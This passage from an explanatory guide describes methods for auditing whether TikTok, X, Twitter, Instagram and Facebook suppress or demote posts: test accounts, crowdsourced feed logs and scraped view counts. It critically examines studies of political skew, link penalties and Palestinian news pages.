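Testing for demotion this way would be harder, because the auditor has to compare view counts rather than check whether a post appears. Suppose the natural logarithm of views has a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of equivalent posts get between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical count. The formula for pairs of twins also works for accounts, with one post from each. The auditor would need about 33 accounts on each side to detect a penalty that halves views, and about 1,400 on each side to detect a 10% cut.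 New accounts also get few views even without a penalty, which leaves little to measure.

### Reader accounts in the 2024 US election

Two large audits used reader accounts during the 2024 presidential campaign, one on TikTok and one on X. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran the TikTok audit, described in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. It is separate from Ibrahim and Girmay's study of posts about Israel and Palestine. Every week from 30 April to early November, they created 21 accounts. Nine watched up to 400 videos from Democratic channels and nine watched up to 400 from Republican ones, with three of each group in each of New York, Texas and Georgia. The other three accounts, also in Georgia, watched none of these videos. For the next six days, each account scrolled through its main feed while software recorded what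 TikTok recommended.

The accounts ran on Samsung phones. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers say they reset each phone to its factory state every week, gave it a false GPS position and routed its traffic through their own servers in case TikTok recognised commercial ones. They attempted 567 runs and kept 323, which produced about 284,000 recommendations. They then used a majority vote of three language models to classify whether each video was political and which party it favoured or attacked. The models used English transcripts, which existed for only 26% of the recommendations.

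Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side. Most of the asymmetry came from videos attacking a party. Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts received anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time.

A skew like this could arise because Republican videos were more popular. To check, the researchers built 48 simple models that recommended videos in proportion to likes, comments, shares, followers and similar figures. None produced as large a Republican skew as the real feed, and most produced a Democratic one. PsyPost, a psychology news site, quotes Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, as saying the differences "can't be explained by differences in how people engage with the content". That claim goes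 further than the evidence, because the models could only use public data, and TikTok doesn't publish how long people watch each video. Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time had the strongest influence on what TikTok recommended next. If viewers of both parties tended to watch attacks on Democrats for longer, a general rule that rewards watch time could produce the same skew.

The accounts differed in more than party. The team matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but the Republican channels were more often run by independent creators and the Democratic ones by politicians in office. TikTok may have inferred that the Republican accounts liked influencers and the Democratic accounts liked official statements. The researchers list this as a limitation and say they cannot tell whether the skew was deliberate.

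*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 accounts on X, in four groups of 30. Left-leaning accounts followed ten left-leaning news outlets, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and the Democrats in the House and Senate. Right-leaning accounts followed the equivalents on the right. Balanced accounts followed a mixture, and neutral accounts followed nobody. None of the accounts clicked, liked or replied. Software saved their recommended feeds four times a day between 2 October and 19 November, collecting 9.79 million posts in total.

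X showed the neutral accounts more from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors it showed them most, right-leaning ones had 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning ones had 12.9%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31.4% and 20.8%. These percentages give more weight to posts near the top of the feed, assuming that the top fifth gets 70% of a reader's attention. The researchers based that assumption on how views are distributed among an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, which may be a poor guide to how far people scroll on X.

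For the partisan accounts, Ye and colleagues measured how much more or less of each author they saw than the balanced accounts did. If E is an author's weighted number of appearances per 1,000 posts, the change for left-leaning accounts is

(E in left-leaning feeds + 1) / (E in balanced feeds + 1) − 1.

Adding 1 avoids division by zero, but it makes changes look smaller for authors who seldom appear. If an author's appearances double from one to two, the formula gives an increase of 50%. By this measure, both sides saw more of authors they would agree with and less of their opponents.

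Elon Musk, who owns X, was among the authors whose exposure fell most in left-leaning feeds. X is unlikely to have been suppressing its owner, so the system more likely predicted that people who follow Democrats would not want to read his posts. The same explanation could apply whenever reader accounts on one side see little of an author on the other.

Personalisation can't explain the tilt in the neutral feeds, because those accounts had followed nobody. The tilt is good evidence that X showed new users more right-leaning content during those weeks, but not that it was holding left-leaning authors back. Right-leaning authors may have posted more or attracted more replies. Ye and colleagues also suggest that X may have given priority to paying subscribers. They did not compare the feeds with what was available to recommend, which the TikTok team tried to do.

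### Objections to test accounts

Test accounts don't behave like ordinary users. The ones on TikTok watched ten videos, stopped for an hour and began again, and the ones on X followed only politicians and news outlets. On each platform, both groups of accounts behaved equally oddly, so the oddness can't explain a gap between them. But the gap could be larger or smaller for ordinary users, especially those with years of history on the platform. Logs from real users can help to show whether it is.

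Test accounts that behave more like real users can be harder to compare. Ye and colleagues kept their accounts passive because each click changes later recommendations, so accounts that start out alike soon diverge. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) accepted that risk in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They gave 68 accounts an interest and an opinion, and used a language model to choose which videos each account would watch in full, like and bookmark.

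Platforms also try to detect automated accounts, and may ban them or quietly treat them differently. The TikTok election team lost 43% of its runs to bans, dropped connections and its own quality checks, and had to stop on 11 November when TikTok tightened its detection. If a platform catches more accounts on one side than on the other, the remaining accounts are no longer comparable. The team therefore matched each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and counted only as many videos from each account as the shorter run had produced. Pecher and colleagues, however, report that TikTok banned none of their accounts.

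An account's earlier activity can also affect its later results. When Hannák and colleagues searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, the second search returned shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after 10 minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. Waiting doesn't help on a feed like TikTok's, which is designed to keep track of what an account has watched, so auditors have to start again with a new account on a wiped device. When they must use an account twice, as in the Chinese experiment, they can randomise the order of the posts so that any effect of the first post doesn't consistently fall on one kind of second post.

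The hardest objection to answer is that the results go out of date. Companies constantly change their ranking systems, and users change what they post, so an audit describes a platform only as it was in the weeks the audit ran.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues tested how long such findings last by repeating earlier audits of TikTok, focusing mainly on a 2022 study by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman and a 2024 study by Karan Vombatkere and others. Both studies were about what makes TikTok personalise a feed. Mosnar's team ran 17 scenarios in January and February 2025, each with one account that showed the behaviour being tested and one that did not. Each account was due to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions.

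The replication took about nine person-months of work over five months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, including a description of the database, and the link to the other study's code did not work. TikTok's web pages had changed since the original studies and changed several more times during the replication. About one item in four was now an advert and one in 20 was a livestream, and the software had to handle both. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team gave up there.

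Some of the main findings did not recur:

| Question | Earlier studies | Replication in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the feeds of two identical accounts? | 35% | 10% |
| Which action influences the feed most? | Following an author | Watching a video for longer |
| Does it matter if an account watches more than 75% of a video? | Very little | Yes, strongly if it plays the video four times |
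| How many recommended videos match the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

Not all of these differences mean that TikTok changed. The team used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of the test accounts. The viewing records were almost exactly right, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for real people who used TikTok through a web browser, as the test accounts did. The recommendation system may therefore never have received those likes and follows, which would explain why they seemed to matter less than before.

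Flaws in the earlier work may account for other differences. In some of the original tests, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the other videos. The choice of measure also had a large effect. Accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar as accounts in the same country when the team measured the proportion of hashtags their videos shared. When the team instead counted any two videos with a hashtag in common as similar, the figures were about 65% for accounts in different countries and 80–90% for accounts in the same country.

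The political findings may be just as short-lived. In September 2025 and January 2026, Pecher and colleagues found that accounts interested in American politics drifted towards videos opposing the right, whereas the audit of the 2024 election had found a Republican skew. They suggest that events in the United States may explain the change. But they also used different software and had their accounts behave differently, so we can't tell whether the news, the method or TikTok's ranking system caused it.

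## Pooling what real users were shown

In crowdsourced logging, real people let an auditor record what the platform shows them, whereas test accounts only imitate the way people use it. The auditor pools these records, which should give each item's position in the feed and the time it appeared. The auditor also has to work out what the platform could have shown each volunteer, because a post's absence from a feed can be evidence of suppression only if the post could have appeared there.

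### Collecting the logs

A browser extension can record a feed while a volunteer scrolls. The extension used in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of Twitter, saved every tweet that loaded into the visible part of the page, along with any links in it and whether the volunteer liked, retweeted or commented on it.

An app can also load the feed by itself. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes Citizen Browser, a program that more than 1,000 paid American panellists installed on their computers and connected to their Facebook accounts. It opened Facebook's home page and suggested groups pages one to three times a day and saved what appeared. This samples the feed at regular intervals, but it records what Facebook would have shown at that moment, which the panellist may never have seen.

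The third method is to ask volunteers to download their activity files from the platform, which European law entitles them to do, and share them with researchers. These files can cover phones as well as computers, but they may have gaps, as TikTok's records of Mosnar's test accounts did.

### The delivery rate

The eligible pool for a post is the set of volunteers who could have seen it, usually those who follow the author and opened the platform while the post was fresh. The delivery rate is the share of that pool that the platform showed the post to. If 60 volunteers follow an author, 50 of them open their feeds the day a post goes up, and the platform shows the post to 10 of those 50, the delivery rate is 10/50, or 20%.

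A complaint has no such denominator, and a follower who says "I never saw your post" may be describing something normal. In *Undress or fail*, a data analysis for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Schacht (2020) found that the average Instagram post reached only 10–15% of the volunteers who followed its author. At that rate, an author who asks ten followers about a post should expect eight or nine to have missed it. The true rate was probably higher, since the group's browser add-on checked only the top of each feed, and only at intervals.

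The delivery rate also measures the platform's choices more directly than a view total does. It excludes absent followers and counts a post as delivered even if the volunteer scrolls straight past it. The audience still influences the rate somewhat, because early responses to a post affect how widely the platform shows it.

After the complaints about TikTok in January 2026, Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* asked readers to donate their own TikTok data, because public data about videos could not directly show whether users' feeds had become less political.

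Auditors can clearly define the pool of eligible posts only for accounts that people follow. When a platform recommends posts by strangers, almost any recent post could have appeared, and nobody can say how often a particular one should have. Citizen Browser had a similar gap, because it did not collect everything a panellist's friends and pages posted. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) could compare what Facebook showed to Biden voters and Trump voters, but some of the differences presumably came from whom they followed.

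### How many sightings are enough

Suppose an author's posts normally have a delivery rate of 20%, and 50 volunteers are eligible to see each one. The expected number of sightings is 10. With n volunteers and a delivery rate of p, the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)),

which here is √8, or about 2.8. Now suppose that one post gets only five sightings. That is half the usual number, but chance alone would produce five or fewer about once in every 21 posts. An author who posts daily should expect it every three weeks.

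Over 20 posts, the expected total is 200 sightings, and a penalty that halves delivery would reduce it to about 100. If all 1,000 readings (50 volunteers times 20 posts) were independent, the standard deviation would be 12.6, so chance could not plausibly explain a shortfall that large.

However, the readings come from only 50 people. A volunteer who starts closing the app after a few posts will miss most of the 20, whatever the platform does. If each volunteer supplies m readings, and any two of them have correlation r, the standard deviation is √(1 + (m − 1)r) times what it would be if all the readings were independent.

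| Correlation between one volunteer's readings | Standard deviation of total sightings | Size of a 100-sighting shortfall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 21.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 41.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 56.6 | 1.8 |

In the last row, each volunteer sees either every post or none, so 20 posts are no more informative than one. An auditor can avoid estimating r by treating the volunteer as the unit of analysis: calculate each volunteer's delivery rate before and after the suspected penalty began, then test the 50 differences. Both periods need plenty of posts, since some posts are more appealing than others. The auditor should also make the same calculation for other accounts the volunteers follow, in case the whole feed changed.

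Schacht tested whether Instagram favoured photos that showed more skin. Volunteers followed selected people who earned money through Instagram, and the add-on recorded which of their posts appeared near the top of the feed. Posts with photos that image-recognition software rated as "racy" made up 38.5% of what these people published but 48.3% of the sightings. The difference passed a standard significance test, but the test treated 2,924 sightings as independent when they came from no more than 26 volunteers, a few of whom supplied a large share.

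Schacht therefore also checked the more active volunteers one by one, and about two-thirds of them showed the same pattern. This is better evidence than the pooled test, although it comes from very few people. Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail*, the published article on the results, reports that Facebook, which owned Instagram, replied that it ranked posts by users' interests and "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". Schacht acknowledged that the volunteers' own tastes could account for some of the gap.

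Sampling too few authors causes the same problem. AlgorithmWatch used the add-on before the Dutch election of March 2021, asking each volunteer to follow three politicians. A couple of large, very active accounts dominated the far-right group and skewed the data. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm*, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung avoided this in Germany by monitoring equal numbers of accounts from each party. AlgorithmWatch still cautioned that the German results did not prove Instagram favoured the far right, because far-right politicians may have posted more pictures with faces and less text, which seemed to appear more often in the feed.

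### What the logs showed on Twitter and X

The closest thing to a large study of delivery rates is a French one, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), which analysed the feeds of 463 volunteers who had installed a browser extension called Horus. The researchers used Twitter's data service to count the tweets from accounts the volunteers followed. They could not check all 182,000 accounts, so they checked the 42,000 that at least two volunteers followed. Those accounts had written 90% of the tweets that volunteers saw from people they followed.

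They then calculated what share of the available tweets each volunteer saw, which is the delivery rate from the reader's side. For any group of accounts, they defined amplification as

(share of the group's tweets shown / share of all followed accounts' tweets shown) − 1.

If a volunteer sees 10% of everything that followed accounts publish but only 5% of what one group publishes, that group's amplification is −50%.

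Twitter showed tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers about twice as often as their numbers would predict. Accounts that averaged more than ten tweets a day had an amplification of −21.8%. Someone who starts posting much more often might therefore see each post's delivery rate fall even if Twitter hasn't penalized the account. To detect targeted suppression, an auditor would need to compare the account with others that post about as often.

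The political results depended on the reader's own politics. For the 92 left and centre-left volunteers, Twitter played down tweets from right-leaning accounts they followed (−31.4%) and amplified tweets from accounts that shared their views (+21.1%). For the 33 centre-right volunteers, it played down accounts that shared their views (−23.8%) and amplified those further right (+88%, with a margin of error from 31% to 168%). There were too few far-right volunteers to analyse. Pooling all the volunteers could have made right-leaning authors look suppressed, because so many of the readers leaned left.

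Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. *Auditing the audits*, a later study that used Horus data to build a simulated Twitter, found that a calculation over all users could suggest that the ranking favoured the mainstream right. When the researchers split users by political leaning, they found that the ranking only favoured what each group already agreed with.

The choice of eligible pool also affects the result. Bouchaud and colleagues compared two weeks of sightings with two weeks of tweets, although three-quarters of the tweets that volunteers saw were less than 12 hours old. An author who posts while most followers are asleep would score poorly on this measure. Limiting the pool to tweets from the hours before each visit would largely correct for that, but it would also hide the effect of the platform's preference for new posts.

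In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used a simpler baseline. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants rated both sets. The tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the most recent tweets and were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

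A calm political writer could therefore lose readers to angrier ones even though the same rule applied to everybody. Participants rated the political tweets Twitter chose slightly lower than those in the chronological set, so its choices don't seem to have matched what people wanted.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, uses data from the summer of 2023. Some participants agreed to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds, 784 of them at the start of the experiment and 599 at the end. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds but 11.3% of those in the algorithmic feeds. Political activists had a larger share in the algorithmic feeds, at 27.3% compared with 21.5% in the chronological ones.

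Some of the fall in news is dilution, because the algorithmic feed also contains posts by accounts the user doesn't follow. These made up about 37% of the feeds that Bouchaud and colleagues recorded earlier that year. If the proportion was the same here, and none of those posts came from news organisations, dilution alone would have cut the news share to about 17%. The actual share was lower, so X probably also ranked news posts down. Liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half their share, which looks more like the effect of a general rule than the targeting of one side.

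Gauthier and colleagues also found a weakness in chronological baselines. They randomly assigned some users of the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for about seven weeks. Those users began following more conservative accounts, and their chronological feeds ended up with 60% more posts from such accounts than the feeds of users who had not switched. A ranking system can therefore change the eligible pool. If a platform stops recommending an author to strangers, the author will gain fewer followers, but the delivery rate among existing followers may look normal.

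### Who takes part, and on which device

Few people will install software that monitors their feed. About 95% of the people The Markup approached for Citizen Browser did not complete registration. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, 17,095 people installed an extension but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

The participants who remain are not representative. Trump voters made up 28% of Citizen Browser's panel, compared with 47% of voters in 2020, and Hispanic Americans were also underrepresented. In Milli and colleagues' study, 56% of participants were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national election survey. Horus recruited through newspaper articles, radio programmes and Twitter adverts, and offered volunteers a report on the political diversity of their feeds, which probably appealed most to people already worried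 about that diversity.

How much an unrepresentative panel matters depends on the claim. It can still disprove a platform's promise to stop doing something. Facebook had told Congress that it would stop recommending political groups, but Citizen Browser found that it continued to do so, according to The Markup (2021). Comparing the same volunteers before and after a given date is also fairly safe, provided they don't drop out or change their habits. But estimating how many users a penalty affects requires a representative sample, and AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* points out that only the platforms know enough about their users to draw one.

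Recruiting an author's most loyal followers is particularly risky. They like and reply to the author's posts, so the ranking system probably shows them more of those posts than it shows other followers. The platform could cut the author's reach among casual followers without the loyal ones noticing.

Browser extensions also miss whatever people see in phone apps. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, and that nobody seems to know whether its feed behaves the same way there as on the web. If a volunteer sees a post on the phone but not on the laptop, the log records it as missed. When volunteers start using their phones more, the measured delivery rate can fall even if the platform has changed nothing. Auditors should at least ask volunteers how they divide their time between devices,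 and ask again later.

### Collections of complaints

Advocacy groups often gather reports from users who believe a platform has suppressed them, as Human Rights Watch did in 2023 for Meta's platforms. Cases documented with screenshots and dates can establish that something happened and give auditors specific mechanisms to test. In May 2021, for example, Colombian users noticed that their Instagram posts about protests were disappearing, and a few days later Instagram said it had fixed the "issue".

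Such collections can't show how often suppression happens or whom it affects most. Suppose a platform wrongly hides 10,000 posts from each side of a dispute. If a campaign persuades 5% of the authors on one side to report the hiding, and only 0.1% on the other side do, the collection will contain 500 cases from one side and 10 from the other, even though the platform treated both sides equally.

### The projects that closed in 2021

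Logging depends on the platform's tolerance, because the company can ban the software or the people who run it. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who ran the Ad Observatory, a project that used a browser extension to collect the political adverts Facebook showed volunteers. Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the company acted because the extension broke its rules against scraping, evaded its detection systems and collected data about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. Facebook had warned the researchers a year earlier and offered them a data set on election adverts, which they declined.

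According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, the researchers replied that they took precautions against collecting names, user ID numbers and friend lists, and that their volunteers had installed the extension willingly. Clark had also linked the decision to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Two days later Samuel Levine, an official there, rejected that justification in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021). He told Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and noted that Facebook had already corrected its account.

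AlgorithmWatch had closed its Instagram project three weeks before, on 13 July, after about 1,500 volunteers had installed the add-on. AlgorithmWatch says Facebook called a meeting in May and complained that the project broke its ban on automated data collection. Facebook also argued that the project violated European privacy law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures of people who had not consented. It said it would "mov[e] to more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat and decided it could not risk a court case against such a large company. Facebook denied threatening to sue, in a statement that Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* prints in full.

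The privacy objection has some merit because a feed consists mostly of other people's posts, and a volunteer can't consent on their behalf. But auditors can do a good deal to protect those people. AlgorithmWatch said it deleted other people's data as soon as the data reached its server. Citizen Browser's software automatically removed names, comments and personal photos before anyone saw the data, and deleted the originals after a month. The Markup also hired an outside security firm to inspect the system. These precautions would not have resolved Facebook's other objection, that its rules banned automated collection however carefully auditors handled the data.

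## Comparing reach from scraped public counts

X and TikTok show a view count on every post. An auditor can scrape these counts to compare millions of posts, including posts from months earlier, without recruiting volunteers or running test accounts. But a view count doesn't show how many people could have seen the post, so the auditor has to estimate how many views would have been normal.

Most scraping studies follow the same steps:

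1. Collect posts by keyword or by account, along with their views, likes and reposts.
2. Allow for the size of each author's audience, for instance by dividing views by followers.
3. Compare different kinds of posts or authors, or compare the same authors before and after a certain date.

### Views per follower on X

Galeazzi's team, whose study of X appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026, call the result of the second step the p-score (it has nothing to do with the p-value):

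p-score = views / followers.

A post that gets 500 views for an author with 2,000 followers has a p-score of 0.25.

Galeazzi and colleagues used two data sets that other researchers had published. One contains more than 17 million tweets about military aid to Ukraine, posted between November 2022 and March 1, 2023. The other contains about 35 million posts about the 2024 US election. The team discarded posts with no view count and posts with more likes, replies or reposts than views, which should be impossible. They then set aside replies, reposts and quotes. The study's headline figure is over 40 million tweets, but its comparison of posts with and without links uses about 9 million.

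P-scores in each data set ranged over about nine orders of magnitude, so the researchers compared medians, which a few viral posts can't distort.

| What the post links to | Posts, Ukraine | Median p-score, Ukraine | Posts, US election | Median p-score, US election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 796,673 | 0.246 | 4,317,988 | 0.056 |
| Another social platform | 65,025 | 0.150 | 483,346 | 0.024 |
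| Other content on X | 1,463 | 0.097 | 24,509 | 0.029 |
| An unclassified website | 730,078 | 0.036 | 851,246 | 0.014 |
| A news outlet | 252,046 | 0.033 | 1,564,923 | 0.012 |

In the Ukraine data, the typical post without a link got about 7.5 times as many views per follower as the typical post linking to a news outlet. In the election data, it got 4.7 times as many. Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that X's algorithm systematically penalised links to other websites.

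The third row of the table doesn't fit that conclusion well. A link to another post on X keeps readers on the platform, yet in the election data, posts with such links had about half the p-score of posts with no link. Something besides a penalty on outside websites must account for at least part of the gap.

### Whether readers or the ranking caused the gap

People may respond less to posts with links. On X, a post gets a view when it appears on a user's screen, so views measure how often X showed it. But early responses earn a post further views, so a difference in response can grow into a much larger difference in views. In an invented example, each view of an ordinary post leads to 0.9 further views on average, so its total is ten times its first batch of views. If people respond half as often to a post with a link, each view leads to only 0.45 more, and the total is 1.8 times the first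 batch. The ordinary post then gets 5.5 times as many views, which is between the two gaps that Galeazzi's team found, although the ranking system has treated both posts alike. Even a large gap can therefore arise without a penalty.

X's staff have attributed the lower engagement on posts with links to causes other than a penalty. Roboin's *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025) quotes Jay Baxter, an engineer at X, as saying that like rates on these posts are "naturally lower even without any algorithmic penalty". Nikita Bier, the head of product, denied that X demoted links. According to Engadget's *X is testing a new way of opening links in posts* (2025), Bier blamed the app's built-in browser, which covered the post so that people forgot to like or reply. X began testing a design that kept the buttons visible.

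Elon Musk's statements suggest that X did penalise links. Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023) reports that in October 2023 he advised users to post long texts because "links don't get as much attention". In July 2026 the investor Paul Graham asked whether X had stopped penalising links, and Musk replied, "We haven't for over a year." Both data sets predate that period, so his answer is consistent with a penalty when the data were collected.

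However, PPC Land's *X drops year old link penalty Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform* (2026) points out that the ranking code X published in January 2026 contains no rule against links. The code predicts whether a user will like, reply to or repost a post, among other things, but not whether the user will click a link to another website. If someone opens an article, reads it to the end and never returns to the post, the system gets no positive signal about the post. Over time, such a system can learn to rank links low without an explicit rule, which affects a newspaper much as a penalty would.

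Galeazzi and colleagues argue in their discussion section that the gap appears in both debates whatever kind of site the post links to, which "strongly suggests algorithmic intervention rather than varying user interest". This doesn't follow, because if people tend to leave X when they click any link, responses will be lower for all kinds of site. The gap also varies a good deal between kinds of site. In the Ukraine data, posts linking to other social platforms had more than four times the median p-score of posts linking to news.

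The researchers also say they took readers' behaviour into account by looking at retweets. They did this when comparing particular accounts, but not when comparing posts with and without links.

They also didn't compare posts by the same author, which would have been the most useful check because people who post links differ from people who don't. In the election data, one of the accounts with many low-scoring posts published 38 times a day, and 97.5% of its posts had links. Its scores may have been low because its followers were tired of it. In the Ukraine data, a few accounts that Twitter labelled as automated produced clusters of posts with unusually low scores.

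A smaller comparison by Harvard's Nieman Lab, which examined 18 publishers' posts in 2026, has the same weakness. MediaCat's *Why Catturd beats the New York Times on X* reports that CNN linked out in 90% of its posts and The Wall Street Journal in 98%. Globe Eye News, which has fewer than a million followers, never linked out, and its typical post got more than 20 times as many responses as one from The New York Times. Nieman Lab concludes that links hurt engagement (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2026). But Globe Eye News also writes a different kind of post, and The Daily Wire used links in only 27% of its posts yet got a modest response.

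Comparing posts with links against other posts by the same author would control for differences between authors. It would not distinguish a deliberate penalty from a learned one, because both would lower views. Still, the evidence is fairly strong that posts with links reached fewer people on X in those years, and that this was in effect a general rule, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

### Whether followers are a fair yardstick

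Dividing views by followers assumes that an author with twice as many followers should get twice as many views. If views instead grow in proportion to followers raised to the power 0.8, an account with 1,000 times as many followers as another would have only a quarter of the smaller account's p-score, even with no suppression.

The p-scores from Galeazzi's team differ between prominent and ordinary accounts, but in the other direction. Among supporters of military aid to Ukraine, the median was 0.479 for prominent accounts and 0.118 for ordinary ones, partly because the researchers chose the prominent accounts for being widely retweeted. The gap still means that a difference in p-score between two groups could come from one group having more prominent people.

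Follower counts also include people who have stopped using the platform, and older accounts have had more time to collect such followers. The counts can also change quickly for political reasons. *Elon Musk's Twitter Takeover* (Safak and Sridhar, 2022) added up the followers of US politicians on Twitter. Between April 25, 2022, when the company accepted Musk's offer, and November 4, the Republicans' total grew by 12% and the Democrats' by 3%. If view counts had stayed the same, the Republicans' p-score would have dropped by about 11% and the Democrats' by 3%. An auditor might then have concluded that Twitter was suppressing Republicans while they were becoming more popular.

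An auditor can reduce these problems by comparing accounts of similar size, age and posting habits. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which used real users' feeds from February 2023, found that right-leaning accounts' gain in visibility disappeared after such adjustments, including one for attention from Musk. An auditor can also calculate how large unrecorded differences would have to be to explain a result. In their TikTok audit, Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that Republican videos' lead on some unmeasured factor would have to be 9.4 times as strong as their lead on comments, likes, plays and shares combined to explain the whole skew. Galeazzi and colleagues did not make this calculation.

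### Political leaning, topics and pairs of accounts

Galeazzi's team found no systematic penalty for political views. They first sorted posts by the political leaning of the linked news site, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Median p-scores ranged from 0.019 to 0.05 in the Ukraine data and from 0.0081 to 0.015 in the election data, and neither side consistently scored higher. The team then estimated users' political views from the prominent accounts those users retweeted or replied to. In the election data, the median p-score was 0.049 for Trump's supporters and 0.048 for his opponents.

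The second result is persuasive because the groups are large and their medians almost equal. The first is weaker because the best-performing category scored about twice as high as the worst. The researchers consider this difference small, and it is small compared with the gap for links, but a penalty that halved an outlet's reach would be serious. Left-wing sites did somewhat worse in the election data, a statistically significant difference.

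The same goes for topics. In the Ukraine data, posts reporting on the war had the highest median (0.143) and posts criticising American military aid had the lowest (0.072). The researchers took this as a sign that Twitter did not intervene by topic, although they found only that no topic appeared to be drastically suppressed. Readers may well prefer news from the front to arguments about budgets, but a moderate penalty on the critics would produce much the same difference.

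Some individual accounts differed far more. The median p-score was 0.084 for The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, and 0.007 for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The two had similar numbers of followers, and viewers retweeted their posts at similar rates. If bored readers explained RT's lower score, its retweet rate should have been lower too. Galeazzi and colleagues infer that Twitter had reduced RT's visibility.

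They are probably right, but the restriction was already public. Twitter had announced in 2020 that it would stop recommending posts from state-affiliated media, and the European Union banned RT in March 2022. The comparison is therefore most useful as a test of the method, since it detected a known restriction.

The other pair is harder to interpret. Donald Trump's median p-score was 0.13 and Kamala Harris's was 0.03. Trump's posts got fewer retweets per view (0.0025, compared with 0.0043 for Harris), and the researchers argue that an account with a less active audience should not have spread further without help from the algorithm. But views are the numerator of the p-score and the denominator of the retweet rate, so extra viewers who aren't fans will raise the p-score and lower the retweet rate. X could have brought in such viewers by boosting Trump, but so could news events that made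 people who would never retweet him curious about his posts.

Two accounts of the same size may also differ this much for ordinary reasons. The researchers found that prominent accounts with similar numbers of followers often had quite different medians. To judge whether a gap is unusual, an auditor should calculate the gap for every pair of similar accounts and count how many of those gaps are larger.

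### Before and after a date

Comparing an account with its own past avoids many of these problems, since its language, subject and older followers stay roughly the same. The auditor picks a date when suppression may have begun and compares reach before and after it. Something else may have changed on that date, however, so the auditor also needs a comparison group, meaning similar accounts that the suspected measure would not have affected. The quantity of interest is

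(suspected group after / before) ÷ (comparison group after / before).

Statisticians call this approach difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same proportion if the platform had done nothing.

In December 2024 the BBC used this design on Facebook in *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*. Its journalists compiled the comments, reactions and shares on the pages of 20 Palestinian news organisations for the year before the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023 and the year after. They analysed more than 100,000 posts in all, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Speaks With BBC News About How Meta Restricts News* (2024). Engagement with the Palestinian pages fell by 77%.

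That figure alone would prove little, because Facebook might have been showing everyone less news, or people might have tired of the war. The BBC therefore ran the same analysis on 20 Israeli news pages, which also posted often about the war, and their engagement rose by nearly 37%. Another possible cause was that Meta's moderation handled Arabic badly, as a report commissioned by the company had found in 2021. To check this, the BBC looked at 30 Arabic-language news pages based elsewhere, such as Al-Jazeera's, and found that their engagement rose by nearly 100%.

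Engagement with the Palestinian pages was about 17% (0.23/1.37) of what one would expect if it had changed in the same proportion as engagement with the Israeli pages, and about 12% of what one would expect from the other Arabic pages. These comparisons rule out a general decline in news on Facebook and a problem affecting all Arabic pages equally as explanations.

The comparisons don't rule out every other explanation. Engagement isn't the same as reach, although Palestine TV gave the BBC its own statistics, which showed a 60% drop in the number of people seeing its posts. Power and internet cuts kept many people in Gaza offline, but they could hardly explain a drop of that size, because Palestine TV had 5.8 million followers, more than twice the population of Gaza. A general rule against graphic images or praise for Hamas might also have affected Palestinian pages more than others.

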